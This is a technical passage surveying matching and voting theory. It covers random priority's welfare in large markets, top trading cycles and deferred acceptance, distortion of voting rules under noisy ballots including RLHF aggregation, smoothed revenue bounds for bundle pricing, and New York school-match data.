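Suppose first that all the flats have the same common value. If 1,000 of the 10,000 flats remain when someone chooses, the probability that none of them has an individual part above 0.99 for that person is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Everyone who chooses earlier has more flats to pick from, so among the first 9,000 people, the expected number who fail to find such a flat is only about 0.004.

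When the flats differ in quality, the same reasoning applies among flats of nearly equal quality. Someone who takes a middling flat could have had any other remaining flat of that quality, so they end up with a poor individual match only if few such flats are left.

This calculation assumes that the order of choosing is independent of people's preferences. Every Pareto-efficient assignment results from some order, but other mechanisms may in effect pick that order after seeing the preferences. Che and Tercieux handled this case with random graphs. In the example, all the flats again have the same common value, and each person is linked to every flat whose individual part for them exceeds 0.99. Some of the first 9,000 choosers may end up with a flat whose individual part is below 0.99. None of these people can be linked to any of the 1,000 flats left for the last 1,000 choosers, because those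 flats were still free when they chose.

Large gaps of this kind are very rare in a random graph. For 10,000 people, counting all the possible pairs of sets shows that, almost certainly, fewer than 550 of the first 9,000 choosers miss out, whatever the order. The share who miss out approaches zero as the market grows.

### Agreement is harmless if everyone cares equally

The theorem allows strong agreement about which items are good, but it requires everyone to care about quality to the same degree. If Ana and Ben both gain 0.5 from having the better of two flats, total welfare doesn't depend on which of them gets it.

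Che and Tercieux showed what happens without this symmetry. Suppose half the items are in a top tier. Half the people value a top-tier item at 1 plus their individual part, while everyone else cares only about the individual part. If the people who care about the tier choose first, welfare per person approaches 1.5. If they choose last, it approaches 1.25, because the others have by then taken about half of the top tier. (Che and Tercieux put the second figure at 1, but that would require the others to prefer the top tier too.)

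Random priority falls in between. The people who care take top-tier items while they last, and the others take whatever suits them from either tier. The top tier runs out after three quarters of the people have chosen, so three quarters of those who care get a top-tier item, and welfare per person approaches 1.375. The remaining loss of 0.125 does not vanish as the market grows.

Matters get worse if the people who didn't care about the tier now prefer the top one by even 0.01. With thousands of items left in each tier, a person's best individual match in one tier is almost exactly as good as their best match in the other, so the 0.01 decides the choice and everyone takes top-tier items first. Only half of those who really care get one, and welfare per person drops to about 1.25, while the optimum stays at about 1.5. In a small market, individual tastes would often outweigh a preference of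 0.01. Weak shared preferences therefore have more influence over who gets what in a large market, which is the opposite of the reassuring results that large-market theorems usually give.

The number of different items also has to grow. Suppose there are only two schools, each with places for half the students, and everyone prefers school 1. The best assignment sends to school 1 the students whose individual part is higher there than at school 2, and the individual parts then average 2/3. Under random priority the places at school 1 go to a random half of the students, for an average of ½. The worst order of choosing gives an average of 1/3. (Che and Tercieux put the best and worst figures at 3/4 and 1/4, but the larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3.)

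Their theorem holds if the number of item types grows at least in proportion to ln n, which is a weak requirement. They also simulated 20 schools with 100 places each and found that the best and worst of 100 random orders differed by less than 1.5%. This small difference doesn't show that random orders are close to the best possible order. In a large market with two schools, 100 random orders would all give an average close to ½, although the best possible order gives 2/3.

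### Many places at a few schools

*Asymptotic Equivalence of Probabilistic Serial and Random Priority Mechanisms* (Che and Kojima, 2010) compares random priority with probabilistic serial, in which people collect shares of their favorite remaining items at equal speed. The paper keeps the types of item fixed and lets the number of copies grow, as when a city has a few large schools.

In their example, four people compete for one place at school a and one at school b. Two prefer a and two prefer b, and all would take either school over nothing. Under random priority, each person gets their favorite with probability 5/12, the other school with probability 1/12 and nothing with probability ½. If a person who prefers a and one who prefers b could swap their 1/12 chances before the draw, both would gain. Probabilistic serial gives each person their favorite with probability ½ and never assigns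 them the other school.

An assignment of chances is ordinally efficient if no other assignment would improve someone's chances of getting an item they rank highly without worsening anyone else's. Probabilistic serial always produces an ordinally efficient assignment when people report honestly, but random priority does not in the example.

With q places at each school and 4q people, the chance of getting the less preferred school falls to roughly 0.1/√q. For 10,000 people it is about 0.2%. To see why it shrinks, we can treat the random order as the order in which people arrive at random times between 0 and 1, each taking their favorite remaining place. In a large market, about a tenth of the people who want any given school arrive in each tenth of the period. They use up its places at almost the same rate as people collecting shares under probabilistic serial, so each school fills at almost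 the same time under both mechanisms. People get the less preferred school only in the short interval when one school has filled slightly before the other.

Liu and Pycia (2012), in *Ordinal Efficiency, Fairness, and Incentives in Large Markets*, extended this finding to a broad class of mechanisms. These mechanisms treat people with the same ranking alike and, in the limit, are ordinally efficient and leave nothing to gain from misreporting. With a fixed number of types, they all give people the same chances in the limit. Random priority belongs to this class if each school has places for at least a fixed share of the students. An organiser who wants these properties therefore can't do noticeably better by inventing a new mechanism.

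Their result assumes that people are never indifferent between two types of item. Highsmith (2026), in *How to Use Prices for Efficient Online Matching*, simulated placing children who arrive over time, where several host homes may suit a child equally well. Choosing among these homes at random can use up one that a later child needs. A mechanism designed to avoid this made about 10% more matches, and the advantage did not shrink as the market grew.

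Predicting when schools will fill requires no assumption about the distribution of preferences. Vijaykumar (2021), in *Stability and Efficiency of Random Serial Dictatorship*, proved that the cutoffs under random priority become predictable even if an adversary picks the students' preferences, as long as the number of students is much larger than m ln m, where m is the number of schools. For 100 schools, m ln m is about 460.

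A mechanism can have predictable cutoffs and be ordinally efficient but still produce poor welfare. Suppose 10,000 students all rank 100 schools in the same order, and each school has 100 places. Of every 100 students, 87 value only school 1. Of the other 13, one values the first 2 schools, another the first 3, and so on up to the first 14. The best assignment has a welfare of about 1,400. Random priority gives every student a 1% chance at each school, for a welfare of 191, so the best assignment is about 7.3 times better. This ratio stays the same if the numbers of students and places grow in proportion. Yet random priority is ordinally efficient here, because students with identical rankings cannot both gain by trading chances.

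### Inefficiency can be frequent and small

*Asymptotic ordinal inefficiency of random serial dictatorship* (Manea, 2009) seems to contradict these reassuring limits. It shows that when every item is different, the share of preference profiles (complete lists of everyone's rankings) on which random priority is ordinally efficient falls to zero as the market grows.

The proof depends on whether there is an item that every Pareto-efficient assignment gives to someone who ranks it first. If there is no such item, each item sometimes goes to someone who prefers another. Following these preferences from item to item eventually forms a cycle, and the people in it would all gain by trading some of their chances of getting these items. In a large market with random preferences, there is almost never an item that always goes to someone who ranks it first.

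Moderate agreement in preferences doesn't change the conclusion. Manea obtained the same limit when some items were more popular than others, as long as the most popular item was at most a fixed number of times as popular as the least popular.

With many copies of a few types, preferences must agree very strongly for random priority to be ordinally efficient. If there are ten types in equal supply, each *k* times as popular as the next, random priority becomes ordinally efficient in the limit when *k* is above nine and ordinally inefficient when *k* is eight or less. Agreement therefore helps random priority achieve ordinal efficiency, whereas in the common-ranking instance it contributes to the welfare loss.

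Manea's test checks only whether a beneficial trade exists, and the gain from that trade may be tiny. For example, he shows that if the supply of each type matches its expected popularity, the share of people who get their favorite approaches 100%, but the probability that random priority is ordinally efficient still approaches zero. Che and Kojima similarly proved that if random priority is ordinally inefficient in a market, it remains so no matter how many times one copies all the people and items, even though the amount anyone could gain approaches zero.

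| Work | What grows | What stays fixed | Result for random priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Che and Kojima | People and copies of each type | Number of types | Same chances as probabilistic serial in the limit |
| Liu and Pycia | People and copies of each type | Number of types | Same chances as a broad class of mechanisms in the limit |
| Manea, main result | People and types | One copy of each type | Some beneficial trade in chances almost always exists |
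| Che and Tercieux | People and types | One utility function for everyone | Welfare approaches the maximum |

Manea objected that Che and Kojima's result applies only when there are far more copies of each type of object than there are types, which excludes dormitory rooms that all differ. Che and Tercieux's later theorem covers much of the excluded case. In their model, the share of people who could gain more than any fixed amount from trading shrinks to zero as the market grows.

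### When everyone's tastes shift together

In a large market, individual differences in preferences average out, but a surprise that affects everyone does not. Che and Kojima considered two schools whose popularity depends on an unpredictable event, such as a good inspection report. Each school is equally likely to become the more popular one, which 60% of students prefer. Together, the schools have places for half the students.

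Under random priority, a student who knows only their own preference has a 45% chance of getting their favorite school and a 5% chance of getting the other, even in the limit as the market grows. Giving every place to someone who ranks that school first would raise the chance of getting the favorite to 50% and cut the chance of getting the other to zero.

The organiser can't fix this by choosing a different truthful mechanism. Che and Kojima proved that when such shared uncertainty exists, no mechanism is both truthful and ordinally efficient in all cases, even with infinitely many people.

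### Top trading cycles and school priorities

Many school districts want to give some students priority at particular schools, such as those who live nearby. Random priority does not account for this. The usual efficient alternative is top trading cycles. In each round, every student points to their favorite remaining school, and every school points to the remaining student with the highest priority there. Wherever the arrows form a cycle, each student in it gets the school they point to.

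In *Top Trading Cycles in Large Markets*, Che and Tercieux (2026) asked how much difference these priorities make. They assumed one place per school and drew all preferences and priorities independently and uniformly at random. They measured justified envy, which arises when a student prefers another student's school and has higher priority there than that student. In the large-market limit, top trading cycles produces no less justified envy than random priority does.

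Priorities count fully only in the shortest circles, where a student and a school point at each other. In a longer circle, a student gets a school by trading away a high priority at another school, and may rank almost anywhere on the new school's list. With 10,000 students, the first round assigns about 89 on average and later rounds assign fewer, which implies roughly 226 rounds. Che and Tercieux proved that the shortest circles assign at most two students per round on average, so they account for at most about 450 of the 10,000 students. Their share of students goes to zero as the market grows.

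The result does not hold when the number of places at each school grows quickly. In that case, top trading cycles produces much less justified envy than random priority. Ignoring priorities is therefore still a disadvantage of random priority in a city with large schools.

### Shuffling the names

All of these good results depend on a particular kind of randomness, and a different kind produces bad results just as reliably. Suppose we randomly reassign the 10,000 lists of values in the common-ranking instance among its 10,000 people. Random priority has a ratio of 67 on every draw, so its average-case ratio is also 67.

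This kind of argument applies to every other truthful mechanism too. If the organiser knew in advance who has which values, a mechanism could hand out the best assignment without asking anyone, and nobody could gain by lying because the reports wouldn't matter. Shuffling the names rules this out, since the organiser then has to learn from the reports who the unusual people are.

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues supplied the two steps needed for a general result. First, running any mechanism on shuffled names is equivalent to running an anonymous version of it on the original table. Second, every anonymous truthful mechanism has a ratio of at least √n/16 on the table with a large crowd and one specialist for each desirable item. The optimum is the same on every draw, so the average-case ratio can't be lower than the ratio of expectations. Both are therefore at least √n/16 for every truthful mechanism,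 even one designed for this distribution. With 10,000 people, random priority's ratio on this table is roughly 30.

Shuffling a fixed table makes people's values depend on one another, because exactly one person receives each specialist's list, but random priority can also do poorly when values are drawn independently. Suppose each of 10,000 people independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of valuing exactly the first 2 items, the same chance of valuing exactly the first 3, and so on up to the first 100. Everyone else values only item 1, and all the rankings are identical. The best assignment is then worth about 92 on average and random priority about 1.5, so the ratio is still about 60.

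The people in this example are independent and have identical prospects before the draw. The problem arises because a single trait, how far down the list a person cares, determines all of that person's values. Che and Tercieux excluded such traits by drawing a separate individual part of each person's value for every item. Real people may well have such traits. For example, some students hardly care where they live, while others care a great deal about every feature of a room.

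In *Inefficiency of Random Serial Dictatorship under incomplete information*, Akyol (2023) allowed a milder form of this dependence. Each person's values are drawn independently of other people's, from a distribution that treats all items alike, but one person's values for different items can depend on one another. Akyol found conditions under which random priority gives lower welfare than a randomized version of the Boston mechanism, which favors people who rank an item first. If no one values two items equally, random priority's ratio of expectations is still below 2, because half of the people get their favorite item.

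No guarantee about typical performance can hold for every distribution of preferences. To predict how well random priority will typically perform, an organiser would need to know how much people agree, how unequally they care and whether the same people care strongly about many items.

### Deferred acceptance, where the typical outcome is also bad

A widely used mechanism can perform poorly even in typical cases. Under deferred acceptance, students apply to their favorite school, and each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choice, possibly displacing others, until the rejections stop. School districts use deferred acceptance mainly because its outcome contains no justified envy.

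In *The Large and Likely Inefficiency of Stable Matching Mechanisms*, Ortega, Ziegler and colleagues (2024) studied this mechanism with independent, uniformly random preferences and priorities. They proved that in a large market, almost all students could simultaneously move to a school they prefer without making anyone worse off. No such improvement is possible after random priority assigns the items.

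In their proof, an arrow runs from each student to everyone whose school that student would prefer. A circle of arrows is a trade that benefits everyone in it. Students typically go through about ln n applications, so each has several schools they would rather attend, and the arrows form a dense network. Nearly everyone in such a network belongs to one giant group in which any member can be reached from any other by following arrows, so nearly everyone is part of some circle. Ortega and colleagues also showed that the trades seldom rule one another out, so any efficient mechanism that makes no student worse off than under deferred acceptance improves the outcome for almost all students.

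Average rank does not show this difference. With 10,000 students and 10,000 schools, both deferred acceptance and random priority give students roughly their ninth choice on average. But random priority gives half of the students their first choice, while under deferred acceptance that share falls towards zero as the market grows.

The loss in utility may still be small. If a student's ninth choice is almost as good as their second, nearly everyone can gain without anyone gaining much. This explains how deferred acceptance can be efficient in the limit when preferences are uncorrelated, as Che and Tercieux found in *Efficiency and Stability in Large Matching Markets*. They also found that it is not efficient in the limit when preferences are correlated. When students agree on which schools are best, too many compete for the same places, and the repeated rejections leave them with schools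 that suit their individual tastes poorly. Random priority avoids this loss in the common-plus-individual model because no one can displace a student who has already chosen.

In New York City's high school match, which uses a version of deferred acceptance, only about 2% of students could have moved to a school they preferred without harming anyone. The prediction for random markets was that almost all could. Correlated priorities may explain part of the gap. In simulations, Ortega and colleagues found that their result holds under mild and moderate correlation between schools' priorities, but not under high correlation. If all schools ranked students by one lottery alone, deferred acceptance would be identical to random priority, and no student could move to a preferred school without harming another. New York uses a single lottery to break ties at all its schools.

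## Noise in voting and in item pricing: when it helps and when it does not

In the smoothed bound for random priority, the noise changes people's actual values, and most of the improvement comes from the value it adds. Voting allows a cleaner test because researchers put the noise in the ballots and still judge the winner by voters' true utilities. Noise can then help only by changing who wins.

The distortion of a voting rule that uses only rankings is the worst-case ratio of the best candidate's total utility to the winner's. Two respected rules have distortion with no upper limit. Copeland's rule elects the candidate who wins the most head-to-head majority contests, and Borda's rule gives a candidate one point for every opponent ranked below them on each ballot. Suppose a third of the voters want A, a third want B and a third want C, and all of them rank W second, although W is worth almost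 nothing to anyone. W beats each of the others by two votes to one and wins under both rules. Because W's value can be arbitrarily close to zero, the ratio can be arbitrarily large. Plurality, which counts only first choices, doesn't elect W.

### How mistakes reveal strength of preference

These ballots hide the fact that voters are almost indifferent between W and the candidates they rank below W. Random mistakes can expose it. In the Plackett–Luce model, each voter adds an independent random error to their utility for each candidate and ranks the candidates by the results. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, the errors follow a skewed bell curve known as the Gumbel distribution, and a parameter β is high when the errors are small. A voter who values X at x and Z at z ranks X above Z with probability

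1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − z)))

At β = 5, a voter with utilities of 1 and 0 gets the order wrong less than 1% of the time. A voter whose utilities differ by only 0.1 gets it wrong 38% of the time, and an indifferent voter is equally likely to choose either order. In the election above, A now beats W with about 66% of the vote, because the two thirds of voters who care about neither split almost evenly.

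The same effect occurs in an election with two candidates. Suppose 60% of voters value W at 0.1 and B at 0, while the other 40% value B at 1 and W at 0. B's total utility is 6.7 times W's, but without mistakes W wins by 60% to 40%. At β = 5, only 62% of W's supporters still vote for W, while more than 99% of B's supporters vote for B, so B wins with 62% of the vote.

Noise in voting does not always make the option with the higher total utility win. If 19% of voters strongly prefer B and the other 81% slightly prefer W, W wins narrowly, although B's total utility is 2.3 times as large as W's. This happens because a voter's probability of choosing the preferred option rises fastest when the utility difference is near zero. A difference of 0.1 raises it from 50% to 62%, but a difference of 1 raises it only to 99%. Per unit of utility, the weakest preferences therefore carry about 2.5 times as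 much weight as the strongest.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, proved that this loss is unavoidable if each voter reports only one comparison. With many candidates, no rule can then guarantee a ratio below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is 2.53 at β = 5. In their bad case, a small minority values one candidate at 1, and everyone else places a slight value on all the other candidates. The minority is just large enough for every head-to-head contest to be an expected tie, so the comparisons contain no clue to which candidate is the valuable one. Gölz and colleagues also showed that a randomized rule, maximal lotteries, achieves this bound exactly. It elects a candidate using a lottery that no other lottery would be expected to beat in a majority contest.

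### Which rules use the information

Alipour and Goyal (2026) proved in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* that in very large electorates both Copeland and Borda have a distortion of at most β(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)). This bound does not depend on the number of candidates, and at β = 5 it is about 5.1. The table compares these rules with plurality and with random dictator, which elects the first choice of one randomly chosen voter. In the table, m is the number of candidates.

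| Rule | Distortion without mistakes, unit-sum values | With mistakes, values from 0 to 1 | At β = 5 and m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland and Borda | unbounded | at most β(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)) | at most 5.1 |
| Plurality | order m² | at least about min(e^β, m)/2 − 1 | between 49 and about 2,250 |
| Random dictator | order m^(3/2) | order m for fixed β | between 100 and about 14,800 |

The proof for Copeland starts from the winner W and the best candidate B. If W beats B head to head, the ratio is at most 2.53 at β = 5. If W does not beat B, some candidate Y must lose to W and beat B, since otherwise W could not match B's number of victories. Applying the bound of 2.53 first to W against Y and then to Y against B would give 6.4.

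Alipour and Goyal improve on this by comparing Y with an imaginary candidate worth nothing to anyone. If W has little utility and still beats Y, the imaginary candidate would come close to beating Y too. B's lead over Y in utility must then be small, because otherwise B would have beaten Y. More precisely, W's utility is at least 1/2.53 of Y's utility and at least 1/2.53 of B's lead over Y. Y's utility and B's lead add up to B's utility, so one of them is at least half of it, and the ratio is at most 5.07.

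Gölz and colleagues had earlier proved a bound for Borda that is 6.4 (the square of 2.53) at β = 5 and 625 at β = 50. The new bound is modestly lower at β = 5 and is only 50 at β = 50, but the older bound is still better for β below about 3.8. Neither Copeland nor Borda can do much better than the new bound when mistakes are rare, because both have bad cases with a distortion close to β.

Head-to-head results are informative because each depends only on voters' utilities for two candidates, whereas first choices also depend on how many other good candidates are standing. Suppose 2% of voters value W at 1 and the other 99 candidates at 0, while the remaining 98% value W at 0 and the other 99 at 1. At β = 5, W receives about 1.2% of first choices and each other candidate slightly less than 1%. Plurality elects W, with a ratio of 49, although every other candidate would beat W head to head with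 about 97% of the vote.

This example requires voters who give full value to 99 candidates, which is impossible with unit-sum values. The bounds for Copeland and Borda also hold for unit-sum values, so their improvement from unbounded to 5.1 compares like with like. But the new lower bound for plurality is not directly comparable with the old figure of order m².

Random dictator fails even when voters agree. If B is worth 0.1 to everyone and the other 99 candidates are worth nothing, a voter at β = 5 puts B first only 1.6% of the time, because an error in favor of any of the other 99 can put that candidate first. The ratio is therefore about 61. All the other rules in the table elect B in a large electorate.

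Giving voters a veto doesn't fully solve the problem. Under plurality veto, each voter gives a token to their first choice, and then voters take turns removing a token from their least favorite of the candidates who still have one. The last candidate with a token wins. Alipour and Goyal proved that, over a broad range of β, this rule's distortion with m candidates is at least β ln(m)/6. This bound exceeds β only with more than about 400 candidates, so it doesn't show that plurality veto is worse than Copeland in ordinary elections.

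All these guarantees rely on mistakes averaging out across a large electorate. If every voter values B at 0.02 and W at 0.01, B's expected vote share at β = 5 is 51.25%, but with 100 voters W still wins about 40% of the time.

The guarantees also get worse as voters become more accurate. In the 60–40 example, W wins once β rises above about 16, because the majority, with its weak preference, makes fewer mistakes and so more reliably outvotes the minority, which has much more at stake.

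### When the mistakes take another form

The first distortion results with random mistakes, in *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Goyal and Sarmasarkar, 2024), used a different model. It places voters and candidates in a space of political positions and measures how bad a candidate is for a voter by the distance between them. The chance of a mistake depends on the ratio of the distances rather than on a difference in utilities. A voter at distance a from A and b from B ranks A above B with probability 1/(1 + (a/b)^θ), where a high θ means few mistakes.

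Without mistakes, random dictator has a distortion of 3 in this setting, lower than Copeland's 5. With mistakes at θ = 2, Copeland's distortion is at most 2 in large electorates, while random dictator's grows at least as fast as √m. To see how mistakes make random dictator worse, suppose every voter is at distance 0.1 from B and 0.9 from each of 99 other candidates. Without mistakes, every voter puts B first, so random dictator always elects B. At θ = 2, a voter puts B first only 45% of the time, and the expected distance to random dictator's winner is 5.4 times the distance to B.

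When mistakes depend on differences in utility, Borda's distortion doesn't grow with the number of candidates, m, at any fixed β. When they depend on ratios of distances, this holds only for θ up to 2. For larger θ, the distortion grows like m^(1 − 2/θ), which is √m at θ = 4. In the bad case, most candidates are far from nearly every voter. Voters close to B rank both B and W above almost all the distant candidates, so those comparisons barely separate the two. A few remote voters are slightly closer to W than to B, and this small advantage adds up over comparisons with many distant candidates, so W can beat B. Copeland's bound doesn't grow with m under either model, so its improvement is more robust than Borda's.

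Both models assume that voters make mistakes independently. Suppose 30% of voters value B at 1 and W at 0, and the rest value both at 0. With independent mistakes at β = 5, B wins with 65% of the vote. Suppose a campaign then leads everyone to overrate W by 0.3, on top of their random mistakes. W now gets 58% of the vote, so Copeland, Borda and plurality all elect it. Because W is worth nothing to anyone, the ratio is infinite. As with indifferent people under random priority, indifferent voters do harm when they all lean the same way, but not when their choices are scattered.

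How an organiser collects comparisons can matter just as much. Gölz and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used way to train language models on people's comparisons between outputs. The usual version fits a single set of scores to everyone's comparisons, and these scores rank the outputs in the same order as Borda. Training also keeps the model close to an earlier version, which can make some outputs practically impossible for it to produce.

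Suppose a model can produce outputs a and b but not c, and nearly all comparisons involving a or b are against c. Almost everyone values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, while one person in 5,000 values b at 1 and the other two at 0. At β = 10, b beats c slightly more often than a does, because that one person's votes for b outnumber everyone else's rare mistaken votes for a. Training therefore favors b, although a has 500 times the average utility. Comparing a directly with b would have avoided this error. Gölz and colleagues proved that the loss can grow exponentially with β in such cases. A training method based on maximal lotteries keeps its bound of 2.53 at β = 5.

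### Selling two items to one buyer

In pricing, the effect of noise depends even more on its form. Suppose a seller has two items and one buyer, whose value for the pair is the sum of their separate values. The seller knows how likely each combination of values is, but not the buyer's actual values. The simplest mechanism sets one price for the bundle of both items.

Selling two items only as a bundle can earn less than pricing them separately. Suppose the buyer has a 90% chance of wanting only item 1, which they value at $10, and a 10% chance of wanting only item 2, which they value at $100. The bundle always sells at $10 and sells 10% of the time at $100, so the seller expects $10 either way. Separate prices of $10 and $100 bring in $19 on average.

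Lotteries let the seller distinguish many more types of buyer. A buyer who values item 1 at $800 and item 2 at $600 would value an 80% chance of item 1 together with a 60% chance of item 2 at $1,000. That is $200 more than item 1 alone is worth to them, so they would pay up to $200 for the lottery even if item 1 were free. A buyer with a different ratio between the two values would prefer a different lottery.

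Earlier work by Briest and colleagues and by Hart and Nisan used such menus to construct cases where the optimal mechanism earns infinite expected revenue and every simple one earns a bounded amount. These cases have infinitely many types of buyer, each valuing the items at least about four times as highly as the type before and correspondingly rarer. The seller can charge each type in proportion to its values, so higher prices offset the rarity of the higher types. A bundle price that suits one type is too high for all the lower types and far below what the higher types would pay. Revenue from any single bundle price therefore stays below a constant, while revenue from lotteries tailored to each type adds up without limit.

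An actual market has a highest possible value, so an infinite gap can't occur there. With finitely many types, the gap is finite but can still be arbitrarily large. It grows slowly in the known construction, where the guaranteed ratio is of order n^(1/7) for n types, so multiplying that guarantee by ten takes ten million times as many types.

### Which noise closes the gap

The construction needs carefully chosen values, so Psomas, Schvartzman and Weinberg (2018) asked in *Smoothed Analysis of Multi-Item Auctions with Correlated Values* whether noise would destroy it. They found that this depended on how they added the noise.

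Psomas and colleagues first considered adding a random amount to each value, up to a fraction δ of the highest value anyone could have. If that highest value is $1 million and δ is 1%, the noise adds up to $10,000 to a buyer's value for each item. A bundle of both items priced at $10,000 then sells at least half the time, even if the buyer originally wanted neither, while no mechanism can earn more than about $2 million. The ratio between the two revenues is therefore finite, but only because the noise adds value that the seller can charge for, as it does when added to assignment values. Psomas and colleagues rejected the model as uninformative for this reason.

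In the next noise model, each value rises by its own random percentage between 0 and δ. The gap can still be infinite for any δ below ½. With δ = 10%, a buyer who values the items at $1,000 and $10 might end up at $1,050 and $10.80. The ratio between the values hardly changes, so the seller can still identify the buyer's type. The construction uses many types that value one item far more than the other, because percentage noise has little effect on the angle between such types when their two values are plotted on a graph.

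The gap that remains is even less alarming in finite markets than the original gap. The proof arranges types in layers, and the revenue it guarantees grows like the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of layers, so it guarantees only a few times as much revenue with a billion layers as with ten.

The noise that closes the gap raises each value by a random amount of up to δ times the buyer's larger value. With δ = 10%, the buyer's $10 item could be worth anything from $10 to $110. Pricing the bundle then earns at least a fraction of order δ of the optimal revenue, whatever the original values. By Psomas and colleagues' formula, the optimal revenue is at most 56 times the bundle's revenue for δ = 10% and at most 455 times for δ = 1%.

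The proof groups buyers by the ratio between their two values. Within each group, no mechanism can beat a single price for the bundle, so a complicated menu gains only by effectively charging different groups different prices. The noise mixes the groups, so buyers with the same final ratio started with a range of ratios. As a result, no group can contain much more than 1/δ times its even share of high-value buyers. A price that earns a lot from one group therefore earns a similar amount, within a factor of about 1/δ, when offered to everyone.

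The ratio becomes finite because the optimal revenue falls, even though the noise only raises buyers' values. The bundle earns about as much as before, so a seller who already uses a bundle price gains little from the noise. The theorem limits how much a seller can gain from a complicated menu. A limit of 56 would still allow a bundle price to lose 98% of the achievable revenue, but the actual loss may be much smaller. Psomas and colleagues call their bound nearly tight, although their example has a ratio only of order (1/δ)^(1/7).

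The guarantee extends to several buyers and doesn't get worse as their number grows, but it does get worse with more items. Even with this kind of noise, there are cases with m items where the ratio is of order 2^m/m. In these cases, each type of buyer wants a different half of the items, and noise of up to a small fraction of the buyer's largest value doesn't hide which half the buyer wants.

### Evidence about voters and buyers

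A smoothed guarantee assumes a particular noise model, so evidence that behavior is noisy in some way is not enough to show that the guarantee applies. Goyal and Sarmasarkar cite research showing that people vote with some randomness, including studies that fit probabilistic models to national elections in Europe. In such data, apparent randomness may reflect voters' mistakes or real tastes that the researchers didn't measure.

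Whether noise counts as part of utility matters less in a large election than under random priority. Alipour and Goyal point out that independent errors averaging zero cancel out in each candidate's total utility, so including them makes almost no difference. Under random priority, people choose items partly because noise makes those items look better, so the noise in the items they receive doesn't cancel out.

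The evidence would need to show that errors are independent across voters, and that people with weak preferences make mistakes about as often as the model predicts. News coverage and party campaigns make independence doubtful, since they can push many voters in the same direction. Goyal and Sarmasarkar also assume that other candidates don't affect how a voter orders any given pair, and they concede that this may fail in real data. The spatial model has problems even without the noise. As Alipour and Goyal note, Stokes showed more than sixty years ago that such models describe real electorates poorly.

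For buyers, the model that closes the gap requires a buyer's error in valuing a low-value item to grow with their value for the high-value one. Psomas and colleagues support this assumption with behavioral experiments. In one, people were willing to pay more for a CD when the seller was also offering a sweater at $80 than when the sweater cost $10. This shows that one item can affect how people value another, but the effect came from the sweater's price and moved people's values in the same direction. The theorem requires independent random errors that scale with each buyer's own highest value, which the experiment doesn't show.

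## Recorded choices and simulations of random priority

An office that runs random priority learns little about how much welfare it produces. When students pick rooms in turn, each pick shows only which of the remaining rooms that student likes best. When they submit lists in advance, the office sees their rankings, but a list looks the same whether its second item is worth 0.99 or 0.01 to the student. The welfare ratio depends on these values, so nobody can calculate it from the records.

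Researchers can instead count how many people get their first choice, second choice and so on. A finer method, called stochastic dominance, compares one person's chances under two mechanisms. If, for every k, the first mechanism gives Ana at least as good a chance of getting one of her top k items as the second does, and a better chance for some k, she prefers the first however strongly she feels about each item. Ortega and colleagues point out that ordinal comparisons like these need only the submitted rankings, whereas measuring total utility requires an estimated model of people's values.

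The argument from favorites also applies to recorded rankings. With unit-range values, if random priority gives a share f of people their favorite item, its ratio is at most 1/f, however people value the other items. A ratio of 60 is therefore impossible if more than about 1.7% of people get their first choice. In the common-ranking instance, only one person in 10,000 does.

All of this assumes that people rank honestly, and some don't. Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026) found in an experiment that deferred acceptance did not get parents to report truthfully, although misreporting never helped them and rarely changed the outcome. Many systems also limit the length of lists, which gives people a reason to leave out schools they think they can't get into.

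### Wide use as evidence

Random priority has survived in many places, and Budish, Che and colleagues (2013) describe it as the standard example of random ordering, the most common way to bring chance into an allocation. Its survival may not be a sign that it works well, because the reasons operators give for using it are seldom about total welfare. Sönmez suspects that they like its resemblance to a queue. In New York, officials wanted to tell families to list their true preferences, and the city's high school directory did so. Pathak and Sethuraman recount that one official wrote in The New York Times that students could now put a competitive school first without hurting their chances at the schools below it.

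Officials also cared about fairness, and some opposed random priority because they thought it was unfair. One argued that a child with a bad number in a single lottery would be last in line at all 12 schools on their list and "would never get a chance." None of these arguments is about how the result compares with the best achievable assignment.

A mechanism's long use is weak evidence that it performs well. Since the mid-1990s, Harvard Business School has assigned elective courses by a draft in which students take turns receiving one course at a time. Budish and Cantillon (2010), in *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem*, found that students gamed the draft heavily. Honest reports would have given 83% of them their favorite course, but only 60% got it. The school had by then used the draft for a decade. An office that sees only the submitted lists cannot easily notice such a loss.

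### New York's supplementary round

The best data on random priority itself come from the 2003–04 supplementary round in New York. Pathak wrote the 2006 draft of Pathak and Sethuraman alone, using the lists of all 8,255 students who took part. Students could list up to 12 of 108 programs, and about 38% listed 12. Pathak drew a million random orders, ran random priority on each, and compared the results with two alternatives.

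| Outcome for 8,255 students | Random priority | Probabilistic serial | Deferred acceptance, separate school lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 60.6% | 60.8% | 47.2% |
| First or second choice | 78.6% | 79.0% | 70.0% |
| Students with no listed program | 219 | 171 | 682 |

Since 60.6% of students get their first choice, random priority's ratio on these preferences is at most 1.65 with unit-range values, compared with a worst case of about 64 for a group of this size. If a second choice is worth at least half as much as a first, the upper bound drops to 1.44. The actual ratio may be lower, but a ratio of 1.65 would mean a loss of 0.39 per person, which is large.

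The comparison with probabilistic serial looks more favorable. Probabilistic serial gives half of the students stochastically dominant chances, and random priority does so for 6%. For the remaining 44%, the better mechanism depends on how strongly they prefer some options to others. The differences are mostly tiny. Probabilistic serial gives about 17 more students their first choice, and it raises the median student's chance of a first choice by 0.03 percentage points. A few students gain much more, including one whose chance of getting one of their top two choices rises by 16.6 percentage points.

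Pathak reasonably calls the difference negligible for most students, but probabilistic serial leaves 48 fewer students without a listed program, a drop of more than a fifth. The calculation assumes that students would submit the same lists under probabilistic serial, although they can sometimes do better under that mechanism by misreporting their preferences.

The two mechanisms give similar results, as Che and Kojima's large-market theorem would suggest with about 76 students per program. This similarity is weak evidence of how close either is to the best assignment, since the two also agree on the common-ranking instance, where both fall short by a factor of 67. The ceiling of 1.65 is better evidence because it compares random priority with the best assignment.

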